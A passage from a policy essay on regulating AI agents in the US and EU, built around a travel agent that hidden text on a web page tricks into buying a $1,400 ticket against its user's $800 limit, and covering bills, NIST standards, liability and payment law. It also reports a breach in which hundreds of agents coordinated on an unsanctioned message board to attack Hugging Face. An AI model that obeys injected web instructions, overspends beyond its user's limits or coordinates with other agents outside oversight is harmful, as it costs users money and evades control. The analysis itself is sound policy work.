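Responsibility is easy to assign for Dots, because OpenAI controls both the model and the agent. But almost all the products in the Index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many were sold by companies that did not make those models. A seller can't retest its agent after a model change it doesn't know about, so the law would also have to require the model's developer to notify sellers of changes.

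### Monitoring after release and the power to suspend

Post-market monitoring could have protected later travellers. If the same page had tricked 500 agents, the seller would have seen a cluster of refund requests for tickets above users' limits. It could then have blocked the page, warned customers and reported the problem. At $1,400 each, the tickets would have cost $700,000 in total, but each complaint on its own would have looked like an ordinary billing dispute. The reporting duty should therefore cover patterns of small losses as well as single large ones.

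The wording of such a duty would affect which incidents sellers have to report. The recommendations from NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. These can include unauthorised financial transactions. But a footnote treats actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. If Congress copied this definition into a reporting law for consumer agents, a seller would have to report an agent that overspent by itself but perhaps not one that overspent because of an attack. The distinction makes sense for researchers studying whether models escape control, but the traveller loses the same money in both cases.

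Monitoring requires a person or software to look at what agents do in private accounts. The seller can reduce the intrusion by counting refunds, blocked payments and stopped tasks before it opens any individual log.

The seller's last duty is to be able to turn off one function, such as payments, without disabling the rest. A regulator needs authority to order this. Suspending payments would not have reversed the traveller's purchase, which the airline would have had to agree to cancel, but it could have prevented a 500th like it once the company noticed the first few. Users also need a way to stop the agent. In the Index, twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that could act autonomously did not.

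The AI Kill Switch Act would require some of these mechanisms for another purpose. Developers would have to be able to end users' access and suspend risky accounts or uses, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for ignoring an emergency order. But those orders are meant for dangerous models, so a fault in booking flights would hardly justify one. The bill probably wouldn't cover a startup selling an agent built on another company's model.

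A recall would do little about an open-weight agent on the user's own computer, because the user would have to install the corrected version.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act protects networks

The Stop Rogue AI Act covers many of the same subjects, but it would do little for the traveller. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on September 9, 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write standards, guidelines and best practices for finding, verifying and controlling agents.

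The sponsors were responding partly to the Hugging Face breach. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. An organisation facing a similar attack needs to know which agents are on its systems and how to stop them. Employees can also activate agents without telling anyone, and outside suppliers can build agents into their software.

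*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes the first four standards in the table, and Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the fifth. The last column assumes that the traveller had connected her work email and that her employer followed the standards.

| Standard | What an organisation would do | Effect on the $1,400 purchase |
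|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keep a continuous, machine-readable list of every agent on its systems | The employer could learn that her agent was reading work email |
| Provenance | Verify who built and operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word | None, because a genuine company built the agent |
| Live monitoring | Watch for prompt injection, data theft and agents that exceed their limits | Little, because the web page and the debit card were outside the employer's network |
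| Revocable access | Allow, deny or withdraw an agent's access at any time | The employer could cut off her work email but not cancel the ticket |
| Logs | Keep tamper-proof records of what agents do | A record of the agent's actions on the employer's systems only |

If she had connected only personal accounts, her employer would not be involved. The airline could use the same standards to check visiting agents, but that check would protect the airline's website, and her agent would pass it. As the sponsors describe them, the standards would not entitle her to a spending cap, a log or a refund.

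NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. The sponsors say the bill requires federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios describes the effect on contractors in slightly weaker terms, as a push for companies bidding on new federal contracts to meet the standards. NIST would also work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to add the standards to existing federal guidance, and CISA would help ensure that civilian agencies applied them.

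Federal buying could still help consumers indirectly. A company that builds tamper-proof logs to sell agents to contractors might find it easier to give everyone the same version. But it would have little reason to add a spending cap for holiday flights, because federal customers wouldn't ask for one.

The bill's supporters include the Alliance for Secure AI, the network security company Palo Alto Networks, and two companies that work on internet domain names, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox's chief legal officer welcomed the bill's promotion of standards that build on the domain name system. The three companies know the problem well and could also sell the solution, which may be one reason the bill starts with networks.

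### A bill for the agent's user

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would help the traveller more directly. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on July 21, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its main purpose is to promote competition. It would require large online platforms to let a customer's chosen agent use their services on the same terms as the customer, and would bar them from favouring their own agents.

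In return, agents would owe duties to their users. The June draft, set out in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an agent from acting against its user's "directions or reasonable expectations". An agent that bought a $1,400 ticket when asked for one under $800 would plainly break this rule. The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that the user can request, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. Companies could not remove these duties through their terms of service. The rule on self-dealing could be awkward for Meta, which plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale.

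The draft would require an agent's provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that its agents complied, but it would not require a spending cap or a confirmation screen. Only a pattern or practice of violations would count against the provider. If its agents bought one bad fare, the provider might therefore face no consequence, but if they bought 500, it probably would. The FTC could then remove the provider from a compulsory register, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

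The draft's coverage also has gaps. It defines an agent by its authority to deal with a large online platform, one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. A small travel site would not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act "as" the user. The bill assumes that agents will connect through a separate channel, where the platform can check their identity and permissions, but the traveller's agent found its fare on an ordinary web page.

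The draft treats someone who runs an agent for personal use as a provider, so a hobbyist running an open-weight agent at home would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the special interface. Registration is supposed to keep out malicious software, but it seems excessive for one person with one agent, and Congress could easily exempt such users.

### What NIST has published so far

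Both bills rely on NIST for technical standards, which it has already started work on. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out aims to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols, and research agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on security and published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do.

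Two blog posts on identity followed. In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on October 27. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until December 18. Its terms are meant to inform later standards, which should help companies mean the same thing when they report on, for instance, "prompt injection".

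Federal agencies have begun to use "super intelligence" to mean AI systems in general, including today's agents, so NIST's work under that name is not about the hypothetical systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. The center that launched the agent initiative, then called CAISI, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

None of this work binds companies, but a future law could build on it by requiring, for example, proof of a user's spending limit and leaving the format to NIST. A draft from Senator Mark Warner's office takes this approach. It gives NIST 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for permissions that are limited in scope and that users can withdraw. That is a tight deadline for something every shop and agent would have to support.

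### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The European Union, unlike the United States, already has a general AI law, the AI Act. It distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system built with it. The company that puts either on the market under its own name is its *provider*. For Dots, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the system. If a startup built a travel agent on OpenAI's model, the startup would be the provider of the system, and OpenAI would have to give it documentation explaining what the model can and can't do.

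Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model, reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties address large-scale dangers and might make the model more resistant to attack, but they don't set rules for how an agent spends money.

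The duties for the agent depend mostly on its intended use. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or managing critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must build in automatic logs, human oversight and protection against attacks. They must also monitor the system after sale and, where necessary, withdraw or recall it. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. The human oversight rule mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems, which is the weakness of confirmation screens.

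These rules are close to what the traveller needed, but they would not apply to her because booking a flight is not on the high-risk list. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. She would have no duties under the Act herself, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

A general-purpose agent can move into the high-risk category when someone changes its purpose. If a company used an errand-running agent to screen job applicants, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the full set of duties. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and hand over the information needed to comply, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave its customer responsible for an agent whose workings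 the customer can't see.

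## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Congress has passed no law about a personal agent that spends $1,400 after its user told it to stay under $800, so who bears the loss still depends on older law. Under that law, the traveller can ask the airline, her bank or the company that sold her the agent for her money. Whoever planted the hidden text owes her the money too, but she will probably never learn who that was. She has lost the $600 above her limit if she can use the ticket, and all $1,400 if she can't.

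Airlines must let customers either hold a fare or cancel a booking free of charge for 24 hours, but only if the flight is at least a week away. The rule would not cover a customer whose flight leaves in three days.

### Whether the purchase binds her

Two laws cover contracts made by software. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) is a federal statute from 2000, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Both use the term *electronic agent* for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. Under E-SIGN, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

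The airline would argue that the purchase is attributable to the traveller because the agent was her tool. UETA's drafters similarly wrote in their official comments that the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. On this view, the $800 limit was an instruction that the airline never saw, and the traveller is like someone who typed the wrong date into a booking form.

She would prefer to compare the agent to a human assistant. If an assistant exceeds a spending limit, the seller can usually hold the employer to the deal only if the employer's own words or conduct made the assistant appear authorized. This comparison may not help her much, because she let the agent book in her name with her card, and the airline may not have known that software was involved. Her argument would be stronger if the agent had carried proof of the $800 limit and the airline had ignored it.

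UETA also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. This may not help the traveller, because the agent made the mistake and airline websites normally show the price before payment. Under ordinary contract law, a court may cancel a deal if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The traveller would have a strong case if the airline had written the hidden text, but a much weaker one if a stranger had.

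UETA's drafters foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt. A court could still decide that a hijacked agent no longer acts for its user, but it seems more likely that the ticket purchase binds her.

### Whether her bank must refund her

The traveller paid by debit card, so her claim against the bank falls under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts. The rule limits a customer's loss from an *unauthorised* transfer, meaning one that someone else started without actual authority and that brought the customer no benefit. If the customer gave that person the card, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The official commentary applies this even when a relative or colleague borrows the card and spends more than the customer allowed.

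Regulation E does not mention AI agents. The bank could argue that the traveller started the payment herself, using a tool, or that the agent's seller started it with card details she had supplied. She would probably lose under either argument, and the bank could add that she received a ticket.

She would have a stronger case if the hidden text had made the agent send $1,400 to a thief, because she would have received nothing in return. Regulation E also protects customers when a criminal obtains their card details by fraud. But this thief would have tricked a program that held the details, without ever obtaining them. Regulators could reasonably treat that as theft, and it would help if they said so before many people lost money.

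Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which is less generous in one respect. It treats a charge as authorised if the person using the card had *apparent* authority, even without actual permission. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held that this was not unauthorised use. The traveller's case is very similar, with software in place of the associate.

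| | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss if a thief uses a stolen card | $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that. Losses can be unlimited if she ignores unauthorised payments on a statement for more than 60 days | $50 |
| Loss if the user of the card had authority | The full amount | The full amount |
| During a dispute | The money has left her account. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate before it must provisionally refund her | She can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates |

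Many card issuers promise customers more protection than the law requires, and they can reverse charges under the card networks' rules. A reversal may be the traveller's best chance of a quick refund, but the airline can contest it by showing that it supplied the ticket the agent ordered.

### Suing the company that sold the agent

The traveller has a contract with the agent's seller, but consumer software contracts commonly disclaim responsibility for errors and cap damages. She might therefore turn to tort law, which compensates people for wrongs that don't depend on a contract. In a negligence claim, she would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A product liability claim would focus on whether the product itself was defective.

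To prove a *design defect*, a claimant in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A spending cap outside the model is a good candidate because the technology already exists. For *failure to warn*, she would argue that the company should have told her about hidden instructions on web pages. The company might point to a line in its terms saying that agents can make mistakes, but that warning would have done little to help her avoid this one.

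Even a strong case about the design would probably fail because she lost only money. Most states have an *economic loss rule*, which generally leaves such losses to contract law unless the product also injured someone or damaged other property. The rule would not stop a claim from someone an agent had injured, for example by ordering the wrong dose of a medicine.

The injured person might still have to prove that software is a product. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, says courts have reached inconsistent results when applying rules for physical goods to software and AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful later, so there is no fixed design to judge. Since Dots tasks now run on several models, a person hurt by a dot might first have to establish which model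 was running.

Courts have begun to apply product law to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge allowed claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over alleged harms from ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

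Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind American courts, but it is good evidence that a judge is unlikely to let a company avoid liability by blaming its software.

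A California law, AB 316, bars developers and users of AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

Some scholars would go further and hold people liable for AI agents as employers are for employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and software with no legal duties can't commit one. Lawmakers could solve this by giving AI agents legal duties, but it would be simpler to put the duties on the companies.

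### Dividing the loss between companies

Suppose a startup builds an agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent does $100,000 of damage to someone else's property. A court finds the startup 70% at fault for giving the agent too much access and OpenAI 30% at fault for a model that was too easy to hijack. The startup is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victim gets $30,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from OpenAI, which then has a largely worthless claim against the startup.

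State rules on joint liability vary. Joint liability is better for victims, but it gives developers a reason to make small customers promise to reimburse them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, according to a summary (2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. That is persuasive when the fault lies in the model, but less so when a startup gives an agent a bank card and forgets to set a spending cap, which it could have done for very little money.

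### The bills on liability

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would settle whether AI counts as a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

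The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court within four years. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists the possible claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful. Deployers would be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications. Otherwise a deployer could ask to be dropped from the case, as long as the developer was available and solvent. A startup that adds payment tools to another company's model might argue that it is only a deployer, while the model's developer would argue that the startup had created a new system.

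The bill would make some cases easier to prove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a court could sometimes infer a design defect from the harm. A claimant could also win by showing that a design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't define that phrase, so companies would not know what it meant until judges had decided several cases.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* also targets "unconscionable" limits on liability, so it could weaken the caps in some contracts. The bill would help the traveller only if Congress enacted a version that treated purely financial loss as harm and let her recover it despite the economic loss rule.

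The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier. Covering earlier harm would help families who are already grieving, but it can't improve a product already released. Barnes & Thornburg warn that it also raises questions of fairness and due process.

The European Union has already adopted a directive that expressly counts software and AI as products. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a European traveller with the same ticket would recover nothing under it.

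Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm. People who never chose the agent need such a law most, such as the Australian who reportedly lost a place in a fitness class when another customer's agent hacked the booking system. They have no contract with the developer to rely on, and they haven't agreed to its liability cap.

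Some federal proposals would instead limit developers' liability. The Fulcrum describes one under which developers would not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools. That may be fair when a fraudster uses a model to write emails, but prompt injection is also misuse by a third party. If Congress adopted this rule without an exception, a company that sold an easily hijacked agent could avoid liability for any resulting theft by blaming the hijacker.

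Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick, and immunity as a carrot that governments could offer companies that accept outside audits and disclose more. The trade makes sense only if the audits prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would. No one has published evidence that they do for purchases made by personal agents.

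### Agents on other companies' websites

An agent can also cause trouble for the websites it visits. Amazon sued Perplexity because the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping inside customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order.

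Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which required it to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges concluded that the Assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

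*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. But the judges limited their decision to computer access on these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A ruling that a user is responsible for everything an agent does would have been very bad for the traveller.

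The decision may not protect other personal agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't relay traffic through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and browser, so OpenAI has a weaker argument than Perplexity that only the user enters the website. It seems odd for liability to depend on where the browser runs, since the user wants the same purchase and Amazon has the same objection either way. But Congress wrote the CFAA to stop people breaking into computers, and a court can't easily turn it into a sensible law on shopping agents.

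On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. By then it had blocked Meta's Muse from its store, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Constantin notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that both moves rely on contract law. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as customers.

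This shifts some of the risk to users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against customers who send agents to its site. Amazon would gain little from suing them and could close their accounts instead. For someone with years of purchases and a library of e-books, that could be a larger loss than the $600.

### The Federal Trade Commission

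The FTC can act for many customers at once. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a company advertised that its agent always asks before buying, and the agent often didn't, the FTC would have a straightforward case. A practice is *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, so overspending of $600 by each of 500 travellers might qualify, even though none of them could afford to sue alone.

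In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, but officials could learn much more about the companies from the responses than from public documents. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve records about the Hugging Face breach, and they might use those records in their own cases.

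The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way of getting refunds for customers, leaving only slower ones. The traveller can't sue under the FTC Act herself or make the agency take her case.

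The FTC's independence is also a concern because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which is assessing AI's risks and opportunities. Anthropic has warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The subpoenas could still be well founded, but a company that has quarrelled with the administration has some reason to wonder why officials want its executives in particular.

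### Florida's attempt to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to restrict AI development through a lawsuit over a product already in use. The state sued OpenAI in the summer of 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged connection to a mass shooting (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

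A temporary injunction applies before trial, so a court normally asks whether the state is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Deaths clearly meet the second test. But the order would stop work on models that nobody outside the company has used, and the evidence is about a chatbot already in public use. The part of the order about minors fits the alleged harm much better.

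The court would also have to define what counts as a new model and decide which guardrails were good enough, with no agency to advise it. It would be doing for one company roughly what Sanders and Casar want a federal department to do for the whole industry. OpenAI's competitors could keep training. OpenAI could end a voluntary pause whenever it liked, but would need a court's permission to end an injunction.

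### Whether liability adapts faster than statute

Supporters of liability point out that courts don't have to wait for Congress. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing law can do much of what is needed during what he called "complete political gridlock". He earns his living from such suits, but he is right that a judge can apply negligence law to a product that didn't exist last year, even if no legislator has defined an agent.

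However, a lawsuit that starts quickly doesn't necessarily settle the law quickly. By September 2026, an appeals court had ruled twice in Amazon's case, which is fast for litigation, but there was still no final judgment. Garcia filed suit in October 2024 and settled about 15 months later. A settlement may compensate a family well, but it gives other companies little guidance on how to design a chatbot. The product also keeps changing during the case, so the court may judge a version that no longer exists.

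Many disputes will never reach a judge. Companies often require customers to use arbitration, a private process in which each customer normally brings a separate claim and the result sets no precedent. The Supreme Court has upheld clauses that prevent customers from joining a class action. These clauses matter most when losses are small. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would use up the traveller's $600 in two hours. Five hundred such customers have lost $300,000 between them, which is enough to interest a law firm, but only if they can sue together. Thousands of customers sometimes file arbitration claims at once to put pressure on a company, though they need an organiser and a common complaint.

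Fault may also be hard to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider the technology socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled standards for judging this. The records may also be spread across several places, including the user's device and the provider's servers, as the legal technology company HaystackID notes. Lior thinks courts can often judge fault without examining how the model works, because a self-driving car that runs a red light is evidence of fault by itself. A $1,400 ticket bought on an $800 budget is nearly as clear, provided the traveller can prove what she asked for. Congress therefore has a good reason to give users a right to their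 logs, even if it leaves everything else to the courts.

Liability seems most useful for serious but limited injuries, where the victim has enough at stake to sue and the company can pay. It also fails when the harm is very large. If a startup with $10 million causes $1 billion of damage, its owners can lose at most 1% of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them far too little reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, which would make lawsuits easier to win because victims would not need to prove a defect, but the startup would still have only $10 million. Congress could require insurance, as it has long done for nuclear power plants. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect companies before anything went wrong, but they could not cover the disasters that Sanders and Casar fear most.

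## Whether development can be separated from deployment

Sanders and Casar want to restrict the development of AI, while Andrew Ng wants to regulate its uses instead. Both positions assume that a law can separate development from use. The June draft of the Great American AI Act used the same distinction to divide power between the federal government and the states.

### What section 121 would do

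Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would stop states and cities from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It sets no threshold for which models it covers, so it would protect a student's small model as well as GPT-6 Astra. It would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It is much narrower than an earlier proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Senate removed that proposal from a budget package in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

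*Development* in section 121 means what a developer does with a model before deploying it. That includes choosing the goals of training, training the model, altering its weights, and judging whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their laws on everything from deployment onwards, including the sale and use of any product that contains a model. They would also keep generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and the powers the draft gives to state attorneys general. A state could therefore require OpenAI to get a customer's approval before a dot spends money, but not to train the underlying model to be careful with money.

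According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the sponsors intend the draft to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt two other California laws. AB 2013 makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, and the draft would displace only part of it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. In both cases the state rule would lose its force, but binding federal rules would replace the frontier laws, while NIST would set voluntary standards for watermarks.

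The watermarking law is an odd item on this list, because a watermark goes onto an image when a customer generates it, normally long after the model's release. If the sponsors count such a rule as regulating development, a court might treat many other rules on finished products the same way.

Bullock expects courts to displace several laws that the sponsors did not list. Texas, for example, prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. General laws against that material would survive section 121, but the Texas ban plainly regulates development, and Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly displace it. Bullock expects the same for Colorado's law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy regulations. The sponsors presumably did not mean to protect people who build systems for abusing children, but a natural reading of their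 text might do so. This suggests that the timing of a company's conduct is a poor guide to which laws Congress should displace.

### Why a rule on behaviour can reach into training

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) concedes that the division between development and deployment has "some intuitive appeal". But in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, it objects that a company deploying someone else's model usually can't see the training data or change the weights. If a state bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm, only the developer can change how the model behaves. A law that appears to regulate a product would then regulate training in practice, and section 121 might displace it.

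There is good evidence that some core safety work happens in development. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to resist malicious instructions. But ARI goes too far in claiming that "all core safety work" happens there. Meta's Sentinel blocks or allows Muse's actions from outside the model, and a spending cap works however badly a model behaves. A company can also run a filter that checks each of a chatbot's replies before the user sees it.

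The filter works less well when a teenager talks to a chatbot for months. The conversation may become harmful gradually, without any single alarming reply, so the company might need to train the model to respond differently to the whole conversation. ARI's argument is therefore strongest for harms that come from how a model generally responds and weakest for harms that come from a particular action, such as a payment. Most personal agent errors are particular actions, while rules for companion chatbots mostly address how the model generally responds.

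ARI also says that proof of discrimination by an algorithm exists only in records that developers control. This is overstated, because an employer's own hiring figures may show that a tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. A tester could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. However, neither method would show why the tool discriminates, which someone would need to know to fix it. Training records might help with that, and under the draft an injured person could still sue and ask for them, but a state law requiring developers to keep them would probably count as regulating development.

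### The sponsors' reply, and a different line

The sponsors' case rests on the exceptions. Lori Trahan's office lists product liability, civil rights, workplace protections, copyright and consumer privacy among the areas where state law would continue to apply. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it would set a national standard for how companies develop models while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, also thought that state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected.

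This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the draft would abolish child-safety laws wholesale, but it doesn't really answer ARI's objection. ARI accepts that the draft preserves rules on deployment but argues that some of those rules are also rules on development.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors gave a better answer in the FRONTIER Act, whose new preemption clause depends on the subject of a state law and not on when the company acts. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It would expressly preserve state laws protecting minors and state rules on deployers and users. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that input from researchers, experts and civil society had helped to produce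 a better bill, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Under this version, a state could require a safer chatbot for children even if the company had to retrain its model to comply. Texas could probably keep its ban too. There is still a real dispute about whether states may go further than Congress on catastrophic risk, but judges can apply the clause without deciding where development ends.

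Anyone who wants to regulate only development or only uses still needs the older distinction between development and deployment. It is hardest to apply when a model is neither clearly unfinished nor clearly on sale.

### When a company uses its own model

OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding agent before its public release on September 3. Whether OpenAI had "deployed" the model by then depends on which of the draft's two definitions applies. Under Section 101, which supplies the definition for most of the federal duties, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party. Section 121 doesn't mention a third party and requires only that the model be available for use, copying or combination with other software.

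On a literal reading of section 121, OpenAI deployed Astra as soon as its staff could use it, so California could have set rules for agents working inside OpenAI's offices. If a court decided instead that "available" means available to customers, those rules would have been void until September 3, even though the agents' work would have been the same under either reading.

The difference may be a drafting mistake that Congress could correct in one line, but Congress would have to decide whether internal use counts as development or deployment. If it counts as development, states lose the power to regulate a stage that can last for months and in which a model may have more freedom than any customer would give it. If it counts as deployment, a developer could face 50 sets of state rules on internal experiments, which is the outcome the sponsors wanted to avoid.

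A federal law can avoid this problem by listing development, deployment and internal use separately, so that it can apply to an agent at any stage without anyone having to classify it first. The FRONTIER Act lists all three among the things an emergency order can restrict, and the draft's safety frameworks would explicitly cover internal use.

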